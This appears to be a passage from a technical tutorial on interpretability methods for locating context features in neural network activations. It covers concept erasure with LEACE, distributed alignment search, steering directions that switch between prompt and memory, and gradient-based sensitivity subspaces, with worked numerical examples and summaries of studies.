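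Canonical correlation analysis treats H and C symmetrically. It finds weights u and v for which Hu and Cv have the highest correlation, then repeats this for combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It is computed by whitening H and C, so that each has equal variance in every direction, and then taking a singular value decomposition of the covariance between them. Reduced-rank regression favours the parts of C with large variance, whereas canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by their variance, so choosing a method includes deciding how to scale C. Canonical correlation analysis would select a context number that barely varies but is perfectly predictable before one that varies a lot but is only moderately predictable.

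### Reading a feature and carrying it

In the two-neuron example, the activation moves along (1, 0) when c changes, so this direction carries the feature. The best weights for reading the feature are (5, −4). The weight of −4 is not evidence that the second neuron represents c.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call reading directions "filters" and carrying directions "patterns". In one of their examples, the means of two classes differ only in the first of two measurement channels, but the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

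They address this by converting filters into patterns. If the columns of F are filters, their outputs are the entries of Fᵀh. The corresponding patterns are the columns of ΣFΣ_s⁻¹, where Σ_s is the covariance matrix of these outputs.

For a single filter w, the pattern is Σw up to a constant. In the example, Σ(5, −4) = (25 − 16, 20 − 20) = (9, 0), which recovers the carrying direction. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* explains that the weights from canonical correlation are also filters and need the same conversion. A filter and its pattern point the same way only if Σw is a multiple of w, meaning that w is a principal component direction of the activations.

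Language models are usually far from that case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights and patterns of 150 linear classifiers, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the class means, but this is nearly guaranteed mathematically because the two are exactly proportional for a least-squares classifier. The weights were also less stable than the patterns and mean differences. When the training questions changed, the least similar versions of the weights had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the other two.

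Estimating Σ⁻¹ is the main difficulty in computing reading directions. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. The usual solution is to add a constant λ to its diagonal, and Sadeghi and Becker point out that this moves the result towards the carrying direction. Their directions have the form (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), scaled to length one. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a small one gives the discriminant if Σ_w has an inverse. In the two-neuron example, the direction is (5 + λ, −4). Setting λ to 4.5, the average variance within the classes, gives (9.5, −4), with an R² of 0.40.

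Sadeghi and Becker used this family to test which directions are best for reading a concept and which are best for steering (adding a vector to the activation to change the output). They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and compared directions at equal side effects on unrelated text. By their criterion, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading directions in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for reading and steering matched.

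Carrying and reading directions also transfer differently between models. If a matrix T maps model A's activations to model B's, a carrying direction is multiplied by T, while a reading direction is multiplied by the transpose of the map from B back to A. The two rules are the same for an orthogonal Procrustes map, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose.

### Removing a feature

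A researcher can delete a subspace by keeping only the remainder, (I − UUᵀ)h. Removing (1, 0) from the two-neuron activations leaves only h₂ = z + e, which has no linear trace of c. Removing (5, −4), the best direction for reading c, doesn't fully delete c, because it leaves the coordinate along (4, 5), which is proportional to 4c + 9z + 5e. The variance of this sum is 16 + 324 + 25 = 365, of which 16 comes from c, so the R² is still 0.04.

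*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a concept-erasure method of the same name, gives the general condition for a matrix P to remove all linear information about the context from the activations. If K is the covariance between the activations and the context vectors, applying P to the activations changes it to PK. The information is gone exactly when PK = 0, so P must map every vector in the column span of K to zero. For categorical contexts, this is the same as making all class means equal. A linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on that class's mean, and the paper proves that when the means are equal, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activation.

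An older approach, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, deletes its weight direction and repeats. In the two-neuron example, a second round would delete (4, 5) and leave nothing. The method also removes more than necessary in practice. With 18 parts of speech as the categories, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions from the activations of BERT, an early language model. A classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, which is g − 1.

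Deleting the span of K by orthogonal projection satisfies the rule, but it can change the activations more than necessary. In the example, it sets h₁ to zero, a mean squared change of 5. But much of h₁ is the nuisance z, which h₂ also contains. Replacing h₁ with 0.8h₂ removes c just as thoroughly, because h₂ is unrelated to c. This changes h₁ by h₁ − 0.8h₂ = c + 0.2z − 0.8e, which has a mean square of 1 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 1.8. No other linear map that removes c makes a smaller change.

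This is the LEACE solution. When Σ has an inverse and the columns of K are linearly independent, the general formula for centred activations is

P = I − K(KᵀΣ⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀΣ⁻¹.

Read from right to left, the formula measures the feature with the best reading directions (KᵀΣ⁻¹), then subtracts the result along the carrying directions (K). Whitening the activations, deleting the feature by orthogonal projection, and undoing the whitening is equivalent. The overall projection is oblique, meaning that it doesn't move points perpendicularly to the subspace where they end up. The formula is the same for continuous context vectors, as *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) shows by erasing a whole embedding.

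An orthogonal projection is enough to remove linear information. It also makes the smallest possible change if the coordinates inside the span of K are uncorrelated with those outside it, which is the same condition under which the reading and carrying subspaces coincide. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the simplest case, that orthogonal projection and LEACE are identical when the activations have zero mean and are already white. When the coordinates are correlated, as h₁ and h₂ are, only an oblique projection makes the smallest change.

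The difference can be large in a language model. The LEACE experiments removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone gives 2.90. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69. A researcher using only the orthogonal method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Some of the gap may be due to the orthogonal method also lacking the correction that keeps the average activation in place.

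Oblique projections can lengthen an activation, as when (0, 5) becomes (4, 5) in the example. In early experiments with some models, this growth built up over the layers until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. *LEACE* addresses this by mixing the oblique and orthogonal projections just enough to stop the total variance from growing. Any such mixture still removes the feature, since both matrices satisfy PK = 0.

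Zero covariance does not always prevent a classifier from identifying the feature. *MANCE* (2026) points out that two classes with equal means can still differ in their covariances, which a nonlinear classifier can detect. The covariance is also guaranteed to be zero only on the data used to compute K. When Punglia and colleagues removed their language subspaces from activations on a different set of problems, newly trained linear classifiers still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy. Erasure can also remove too much. If K is square and invertible, the only matrix P with PK = 0 is zero, so LEACE deletes the entire activation even if all the covariances are tiny.

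### Separate axes for several features

The nuisance z could itself be a context feature. Neuroscientists often face this situation and handle it with targeted dimensionality reduction. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a field of dots, depending on a cue. They analysed 388 single-neuron and 1,014 multi-neuron recordings from in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most single neurons responded to a mixture of the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the cue.

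To separate choice, motion, colour and context, Mante and colleagues first reduced noise by keeping only the top 12 principal components of the averaged responses. They used regression to estimate how strongly each recorded unit's firing rate depended on each variable. The coefficients for one variable across all units form a vector. The regression predicts activity from the variables, not the reverse, so these vectors are carrying directions. Finally, they made the four vectors perpendicular to get one axis per variable.

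The last step can change what an axis measures. In the two-neuron example, regressing the activations on both c and z gives the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the procedure starts with c, the axis for c stays at (1, 0) and has an R² of 0.20. If it starts with z, the axis for c becomes (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the nuisance and has an R² of 0.50. The order matters unless the vectors are already nearly perpendicular. In one of the two monkeys, the vectors for colour and choice were so similar that the final colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance. The choice axis had absorbed most of what the two vectors shared, so that small fraction doesn't show that colour had little effect on the neurons.

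The results were otherwise reliable. When Mante and colleagues estimated everything separately from two halves of the trials, the population responses from one half explained 94% of the variance in the other. But reliability doesn't show that one axis per variable is enough. Using a newer method, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found that the prefrontal cortex represents context, decisions and sensory information in several dimensions each, and that these representations change during a decision.

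## How is an orthogonal matrix trained by swapping activations?

A subspace fitted to H and C can track a feature that the network ignores, such as the energy of the pendulum. Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits the subspace to the network's output instead. It searches for a subspace whose contents, when moved from one input to another, change the output as a hypothesis predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced the method.

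The hypothesis is a small program with intermediate variables. For example, a network that decides whether two statements are both true might first work out whether each one is true and then combine the results. If it does, some subspace should encode whether the first statement is true. Copying the contents of that subspace from an input where the first statement is true to one where it is false should have the same effect as making the first statement true.

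### The swap and the loss

Training needs many pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and starts with an arbitrary d × d orthogonal matrix R. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations h_base and h_source.
2. Rotate both activations, giving Rh_base and Rh_source.
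3. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh_base with those of Rh_source.
4. Rotate the result back by multiplying it by Rᵀ, giving h′.
5. Run the rest of the network on the base input with h′ in place of h_base.
6. Adjust R so that the output moves closer to the one that the hypothesis predicts, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the same swap as in the test for causal use. If the first k rows of R become the columns of U, and P = UUᵀ, then

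h′ = (I − P)h_base + Ph_source.

If y* is the output that the hypothesis predicts for a pair, the loss is

L(R) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y* | base input, h′),

where the sum runs over N pairs and p is the probability that the network gives to y* after the swap. The context vectors matter only indirectly, because the context features of the base and the source determine y*. No formula gives the best R, since h′ passes through all the later layers before it affects the loss, so training relies on gradient descent. The usual score for the result is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

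This loss does not reward a direction that the network does not use, such as u₂ in the French and English example when the next layer computes only u₁·h.

The last d − k rows of R don't affect P, so they don't need to be learned. Geiger and colleagues point out that finding a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional activation takes about 1,024 numbers, whereas the full matrix has 262,144. Feucht and colleagues accordingly trained only a d × k matrix in their work on arithmetic. When k = 1, training finds a single direction, which takes little enough compute to repeat many times. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate direction for every layer and every position in its sentence templates.

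### A network with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "and". Its two inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights into the hidden layer rotate the inputs by 20°, so that

h₁ = cos(20°)x₁ − sin(20°)x₂ and h₂ = sin(20°)x₁ + cos(20°)x₂.

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means true. The network gets all four inputs right:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
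|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Suppose the first neuron holds the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first neuron's activation from the source to the base should then be equivalent to computing "true and true", so the output should be true. Instead, the swap gives the activation (0.60, 0.94) and an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which represents false.

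We can instead swap the coordinate along a rotated direction, u₁ = (cos 20°, sin 20°) = (0.94, 0.34). This direction undoes the rotation by the weights, so the coordinate along it equals the first input. That coordinate is 0.94 × (−0.34) + 0.34 × 0.94 = 0 for the base and 0.94 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 1.28 = 1 for the source. Replacing the 0 with the 1 adds u₁ to the base activation, which becomes (0.60, 1.28). The output is then +0.08, which means true, as predicted.

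The four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping the rotated coordinate produces the predicted output for all 16 pairs, and swapping the first neuron does so for 15, failing only on the pair above. Making no swap would still produce the predicted output for 12. A wrong direction can therefore reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 94%, so the score means little unless it is compared with simpler alternatives.

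### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if w = x and y = z both hold or both fail. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. A small three-layer network learned the task perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. The natural hypothesis is that it computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. To test this, DAS assigns each of these two results its own block of rotated coordinates, and a swap can take the blocks from different source inputs.

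The table shows the best interchange intervention accuracy for this hypothesis and two alternative hypotheses, across several network and subspace sizes. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Intermediate variables in the hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x, and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Only which object w is | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

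These are scores on the training pairs, from the best of three runs. In the first layer, the best assignment of whole neurons to the two equalities reached only 0.73. Trying every assignment would be impractical even in such a small network, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32 neurons. The low scores in later layers make sense if the network has already combined the two equalities by then and no longer stores them separately.

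A perfect score doesn't show what the subspace encodes, so Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation for w = x and trained a second rotation inside that subspace to look for a part that encoded the identity of w. The accuracy stayed at 0.50 or 0.51, which suggests that the subspace encodes the relation itself rather than the objects.

The second experiment, which turned out differently, used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when they differ in a single word. For example, "someone is talking in a taxi" entails "someone is talking in a car." Negation reverses the relation, so not playing sitars doesn't entail not playing instruments. The hypothesis had two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found subspaces for both in layer 9, with an accuracy of 1.00, while the whole neurons closest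 to those subspaces reached 0.51.

Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace and used it to find the identities of the individual words with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent representation of entailment was a pair of word representations. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, because later layers can compute the relation from the words. A subspace that holds the causes of a variable can therefore pass the same test as one that holds the variable itself. Distinguishing the two requires swapping only some of the causes, such as one word without the other.

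Geiger and colleagues also tested whether training the matrix could produce a high score in any network. They applied DAS to networks with random weights, which answered the equality task no better than chance. In small networks, the swaps never worked better than chance either. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, swap accuracy rose because the search had far more random structure to use. A high score is therefore better evidence when the layer is small or the subspace is a tiny part of it.

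DAS can also fail with large subspaces in a trained language model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the carry in column addition using Boundless DAS, a variant that learns k as well as R. In two versions of a model, the learned subspace had more than 2,100 dimensions, over half of the activation. On new problems, swapping these dimensions produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Accuracy was also low on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting alone doesn't explain the failure. The carry might be at another position or spread over several layers, or the optimisation might have missed it, so a failed search doesn't prove that the model lacks the variable.

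### Answering from the prompt or from memory

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) identifies the direction that determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory, one of the clearest results of this kind for a context feature. The direction was found using prompts with an instruction to follow or ignore a false statement such as "Paris is in England". Most of the statements came from invented encyclopedia-style paragraphs covering 23 kinds of fact, such as citizenship and capital cities.

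They scored models by pair accuracy, which counts an example only if the model answers correctly both when told to use the context and when told to ignore it. If the context says that the capital of France is London, the model has to answer "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. A model that always answers from the context would score zero. To get a model that reliably did both, they fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples.

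#### Finding the layer

To choose a layer for DAS, Minder and colleagues looked for layers whose attention outputs would switch the answer when copied from a source prompt with one instruction into the same prompt with the other instruction. They copied only at the last token, where the model produces its answer. A model with 32 layers has over four billion possible sets of layers, so they searched step by step. First they copied a growing range of layers, starting from the bottom, until the source prompt's answer became likely somewhere in the network. Then they dropped layers from the bottom of the range for as long as the effect lasted. If later layers suppressed the new answer, they added those too.

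Changing activations in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. To test whether these layers select the source or retrieve the answer itself, Minder and colleagues used the model to convert its activation at each layer into probabilities for the two answers. The answer from the context remained improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that the choice of source comes before the answer. The evidence is less clear for answers from memory, which appear mainly in layers 13 to 18, overlapping with the layers that handle the instruction.

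#### Training the direction

They then trained a single unit vector u on the residual stream after layer 16, with P = uuᵀ. The base and the source had the same statement and question but opposite instructions. If u carries the instruction, the swap should make the model give the source's answer, so they used that answer as y* in the loss. They trained on swaps in both directions, using only examples that the model already answered correctly under both instructions.

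Swapping one dimension out of 4,096 produces most of the effect of swapping the whole activation after layer 16. Swapping the whole activation switches the answer, which is unsurprising because the prompts differ only in the instruction.

Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction from the prompt and setting the coordinate along u by hand:

h′ = (I − P)h + cu,

with c = 6 for following the context and c = −6 for using memory. They chose these values on a separate set of examples. With this edit, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. A fixed number in one layer thus replaced the instruction in most cases.

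#### Transfer to other versions and models

The same direction, u, also worked in versions of Llama-3.1-8B other than the one used to find it. In the ordinary instruction-following model, which was not trained on this task, it gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what the model achieved with written instructions. In the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, pair accuracy was 0% without examples in the prompt, but with ten worked examples it exceeded that of the fine-tuned model under the same edit. The direction was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, possibly because that version's weights were furthest from those of the model used to find u.

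The successful transfers suggest that fine-tuning used a direction that already existed. Minder and colleagues found further support for this by comparing different versions of the model. The distance between the two instructions' coordinates along u had a correlation of 0.91 with pair accuracy. Versions that follow the instruction well also tend to separate the two cases more along u, although the correlation doesn't show that the separation causes the better performance.

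The directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B worked similarly. The best settings for following the context were 150 in Gemma and −5 in Mistral, and the best for ignoring it were −100 and 5, respectively. The reversed signs in Mistral don't matter, because u and −u span the same line. The settings also differ in magnitude, so a setting for one model can't be reused in another.

The direction has limits even within Llama. Both fine-tuning and setting c by hand worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context, as with "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it had to use a false value in a further calculation, as with "5 + 1 = 8".

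#### Later tests

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, extended the method to models that process images. Each of their questions, such as the colour of a watermelon shown as red, has one answer in an altered picture and another in general knowledge. They trained the direction in fine-tuned versions of six models and applied it to the original versions without any instruction. Average pair accuracy was 14.7% with written instructions, 37.7% with the direction and 52.7% with fine-tuning. A random direction at the same layers gave 5.9%, so editing an arbitrary direction is not enough.

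However, a trained direction isn't necessarily the best one for steering. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the method of Minder and colleagues with a difference of means, using four models and two datasets of conflicting facts. The trained direction raised the share of answers from memory by 2 to 26 percentage points, and the share from the context by 3 to 9 points. The difference of means had a larger effect in all 16 comparisons. Lou and colleagues were proposing the difference of means, so this result calls for some caution, but it fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering directions lie close to the mean difference.

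It is also unclear how much an unedited model relies on such a direction, because a constant chosen to work well may differ from the values that occur naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied a related feature using only natural values. They presented the same false claim either as definite or as an unverified rumour, and models followed the definite version more often. Shih and colleagues took the mean difference between the two presentations on prompts with true claims, then swapped the coordinates along that difference between prompts with false claims.

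Swapping at eight layers, in both directions, reduced the gap between how often the models followed the context when it made definite claims and when it reported rumours. The reduction was 68% in a Qwen model, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. A reduction of 100% would make the two rates equal, and 200% would exchange them completely. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. The natural values therefore matter, but most of the effect of the wording is not carried by them.

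The directions also depended on the subject of the questions. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from questions about materials closed 57%. Minder and colleagues had found much better transfer between datasets and described their subspace as fundamental. The two results are compatible, because Minder and colleagues studied an explicit instruction and this study examined the apparent reliability of a claim. Together, though, they make it less likely that a single direction always controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory.

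### Three ways to choose a pronoun

In the prompt-or-memory task, the experimenters could vary the instruction alone, but it is harder to separate several features that all influence the model's answer. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, which studies how models reuse a person's pronoun. A typical text introduces a technician as "they", mentions a customer who is "she", then leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. People find this trivial, but adding the sentence about the customer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 83% to 51%.

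Trinley and colleagues considered three mechanisms. The model might bind the technician to the stated pronoun and retrieve it (group binding), repeat the most recent pronoun (recency), or use the pronoun it associates with the occupation (stereotype). In the example, these give "they", "she" and "he", respectively. The study covers only three pronouns, so guessing among them would be right a third of the time.

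Each of the three datasets has 14,400 examples in which two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one. Boundless DAS then trained a rotation for each mechanism in six models. In an initial search over layers, the best interchange intervention accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, so every mechanism had a subspace that could change the answer.

After full training, every mechanism in Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 0.82 on every dataset, including those designed to distinguish it from the others, so these scores don't show that the subspaces are different. A flexible rotation trained on a dataset can apparently learn to produce the required pronouns whichever mechanism it is meant to represent.

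A stricter test was to freeze the trained rotations and apply all three to each dataset. On the dataset where recency disagrees with the other two mechanisms, the recency rotation had the highest score in all six models. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.32 for group binding and 0.39 for stereotype. On the dataset where stereotype disagrees with the other two, the recency rotation had the lowest score in all six models. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail together. Trinley and colleagues describe the three as separable subspaces, but this test only separates the recency subspace from one or more overlapping subspaces that link a pronoun to an occupation.

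They also report that a combination of the mechanisms accounts for 91–99.5% of the behaviour of ten models. The combination gives each pronoun a the score

w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s],

where g, r and s are the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to the models' outputs. The scores then determine a probability for each pronoun.

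The percentages measure how similar these probabilities are to the models' own, not how many answers the formula predicts correctly. This standard is lenient, since group binding alone reaches a similarity of at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models. Removing group binding lowers the similarity by at most 0.024 and sometimes raises it, so recency and stereotype together fit the outputs almost as well as all three. Trinley and colleagues measured these outputs by swapping whole activations, without any trained rotation, so the close fit is evidence about which pronouns the models give higher probability, but not about the subspaces that DAS found.

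## What do the network's own gradients add?

Distributed alignment search uses gradients to train a matrix, but gradients can also serve as data, as activations and context vectors do. A researcher picks one number that the network outputs and uses backpropagation to compute its derivative with respect to each of the d entries of an activation h. These derivatives form a vector g. Given many such vectors, the researcher can compute a subspace from a formula, with no training.

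Call the chosen number f(h). It might be the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Paris", where a logit is the score that a language model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. If δ is a small change to the activation, then

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + gᵀδ.

A small change perpendicular to g has almost no effect on the output. Unlike H and C, gradients can distinguish the two networks in the French and English example, because g is u₁ in one network and u₁ + u₂ in the other.

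### Finding the sensitive directions

In a nonlinear network, g varies from input to input. A plain average would be misleading, because a direction that raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half would average out to zero. The usual solution is to average the outer products:

G = E[ggᵀ].

For a unit vector u, uᵀGu = E[(gᵀu)²] is the mean squared rate at which f changes along u. The top k eigenvectors of G are the k perpendicular directions with the largest total mean squared rate of change. In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) call the span of these eigenvectors the active subspace. They prove that each eigenvalue equals the mean squared derivative of f along its eigenvector, so the sum of the discarded eigenvalues is the sensitivity of f to directions outside the subspace.

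Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which depends only on the single quantity 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. Ranking the inputs by importance puts x₁ first but doesn't reveal this. The gradient is always a multiple of (0.7, 0.3), so G has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and one gradient is enough to find the direction.

A researcher can estimate G from M inputs as G ≈ YYᵀ, where the columns of Y are the gradients at those inputs divided by √M. The eigenvectors of this estimate are the left singular vectors of Y. The estimate doesn't subtract the mean gradient, because a linear output has the same gradient everywhere and subtracting the mean would leave only zeros.

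Gradients are efficient data because one backward pass gives all d derivatives. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) point out in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* that for a linear map of rank r, r gradients are generally enough to find the sensitive subspace, whereas output values alone would require samples in all d directions. When the output has many components, such as all the logits, they take the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the components, using uncorrelated weights with mean zero and variance one. The resulting G adds up the sensitivities of all the components.

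The meaning of G depends on the choice of f. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the gradients of a separate predictor, trained to recognise a concept from activations. The top eigenvector of G shows what this predictor is sensitive to, which is evidence that the activations track the concept. Gradients of the network's own output are needed for evidence that the network causally uses it.

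G also depends on the choice of inputs. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a conjecture that training builds the structure of G into each layer's weights. If so, researchers could find the sensitive directions without computing gradients. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a counterexample in which nearly every input is the same point. G then reflects the sensitivity at that point, and the learned weights are almost uncorrelated with G. Similarly, a context feature that affects the output in only a few of the sampled texts may contribute little to G.

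### Combining sensitivity with context

The most sensitive directions may have nothing to do with the context. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, which vary independently and have uncorrelated gradients:

| Coordinate | Variance due to the context | Mean squared gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The first coordinate ranks highest by class means, and the third ranks highest by G alone. The product estimates the mean squared change in the output that the context causes through each coordinate. By this measure, the second coordinate accounts for 98% of the effect.

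Otto and colleagues solve a similar problem for simulations of fluids, where disturbances with little variance can grow and dominate the flow. Principal components tend to discard such disturbances. Otto and colleagues therefore choose a projection P of rank k that minimises

tr[G(I − P)W(I − P)ᵀ],

where W measures how much the state of the fluid varies in each direction. If the gradient and the state are independent draws, this is the mean squared first-order effect of whatever the projection leaves out.

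We can adapt this to context features by restricting W to the variation that the context explains. Let Σ_C = CᵀC/n be the covariance matrix of the context vectors, and assume it has an inverse. Regressing the activations on the context vectors gives predictions whose covariance is W = KΣ_C⁻¹Kᵀ. For categories, this is the covariance of the class means. The solution then takes three steps:

1. Set X = KΣ_C^(−1/2), so that W = XXᵀ.
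2. Compute the singular value decomposition YᵀX = LDVᵀ.
3. Keep the k largest singular values and set P = XV_kD_k⁻¹L_kᵀYᵀ.

Each entry of YᵀX combines one gradient with one way the context moves the activation, so it is large only if that movement affects the output. Making the columns of XV_k orthonormal gives U. With a single context number, U is the direction K, and the gradients only measure how strongly the output responds to it. With several context numbers, the gradients also determine which directions to keep.

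If the method keeps all m directions and KᵀGK has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

P = K(KᵀGK)⁻¹KᵀG.

The part of an activation that LEACE removes has the same formula, but with Σ⁻¹ in place of G. Using G therefore replaces the best reading directions with directions to which later layers are sensitive.

Otto and colleagues' results don't show how well the context version works, since their experiments used the full variance of the state. The context version also averages gradients and context separately, so it would report an effect even if the output is sensitive to a direction only in legal texts and the context moves activations along it only in medical texts.

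The slope of a function can also be a poor guide to its overall variation. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, prove that for Gaussian inputs, the same expression with W = Σ is an upper bound on the error of predicting f from the projection alone. They warn that minimising the bound may not minimise the error and, in the worst case, maximises it. For example, the function f = h₁ + 0.1 sin(100h₂) has a mean squared derivative of 1 along h₁ and about 50 along h₂, yet the h₂ term adds or subtracts at most 0.1. If both inputs have a variance of 1, h₁ accounts for over 99% of the variance in the output.

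### Scoring a subspace on one input

Gradients can also estimate how much a given subspace contributes to one output. Removing the projection Ph from an activation lowers f by about

gᵀPh,

which is the first-order attribution score. Removing the projection sets it to zero, which may be an unusual value for the network. A researcher can instead choose a baseline activation h_base, such as an average or the activation from a text with a different context, and use

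gᵀP(h − h_base).

This estimates the drop in f from swapping in the baseline's projection. One gradient can score every possible subspace, whereas testing each by intervention would need a separate run of the later layers.

The estimate is exact when the output is linear. If h comes from the French text, h_base comes from the English text, and P projects onto u₂, then P(h − h_base) = 6u₂. The score is 0 for the network that computes u₁·h and 6 for the network that computes (u₁ + u₂)·h, which matches the drop in the second network's output from 9 to 3.

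The estimate can fail when the output is saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to increases. Suppose f = min(x, 1), where x is the coordinate in the subspace, and x is 3 for the input and −3 for the baseline. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero, although swapping would lower the output from 1 to −3. Curvature can also produce a large score when swapping has no effect. If f = x², the gradient at 3 is 6 and the score is 6 × 6 = 36, but the output is 9 for both the input and the baseline.

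Integrated gradients address both problems by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

ḡ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(h_base + α(h − h_base)) dα.

The score becomes ḡᵀP(h − h_base). In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first two-thirds of the path and 0 afterwards, so the score is (2/3) × 6 = 4, which is the true change. In the curved example, the average gradient is zero, so the score is zero, which is also correct.

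In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) chose integrated gradients to measure how features in neighbouring layers affect each other, partly because the method satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all parts add up to the total change in the output. But a part's score can still differ from the effect of swapping that part alone. For example, let f = xy, with both coordinates 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Each coordinate gets a score of 0.5, but setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 1.

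Integrating the gradient along a path that changes only the subspace gives the exact effect of the swap. But for a single subspace, running the network with and without the swap gives the same number with less compute. First-order scores are therefore most useful for searching through many subspaces, and the promising ones can then be checked with real swaps.

### Observable propagation

A direction can also be computed from the network's weights, with almost no data. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) start from an observable, a weighted sum of the model's logits, such as the logit of "she" minus that of "he" for pronouns. The coefficients of this sum form a vector n. If the rest of the network were a single matrix A applied to the activation h, the observable would be nᵀAh = (Aᵀn)ᵀh. Its gradient with respect to h is Aᵀn, the direction in activation space that determines the observable.

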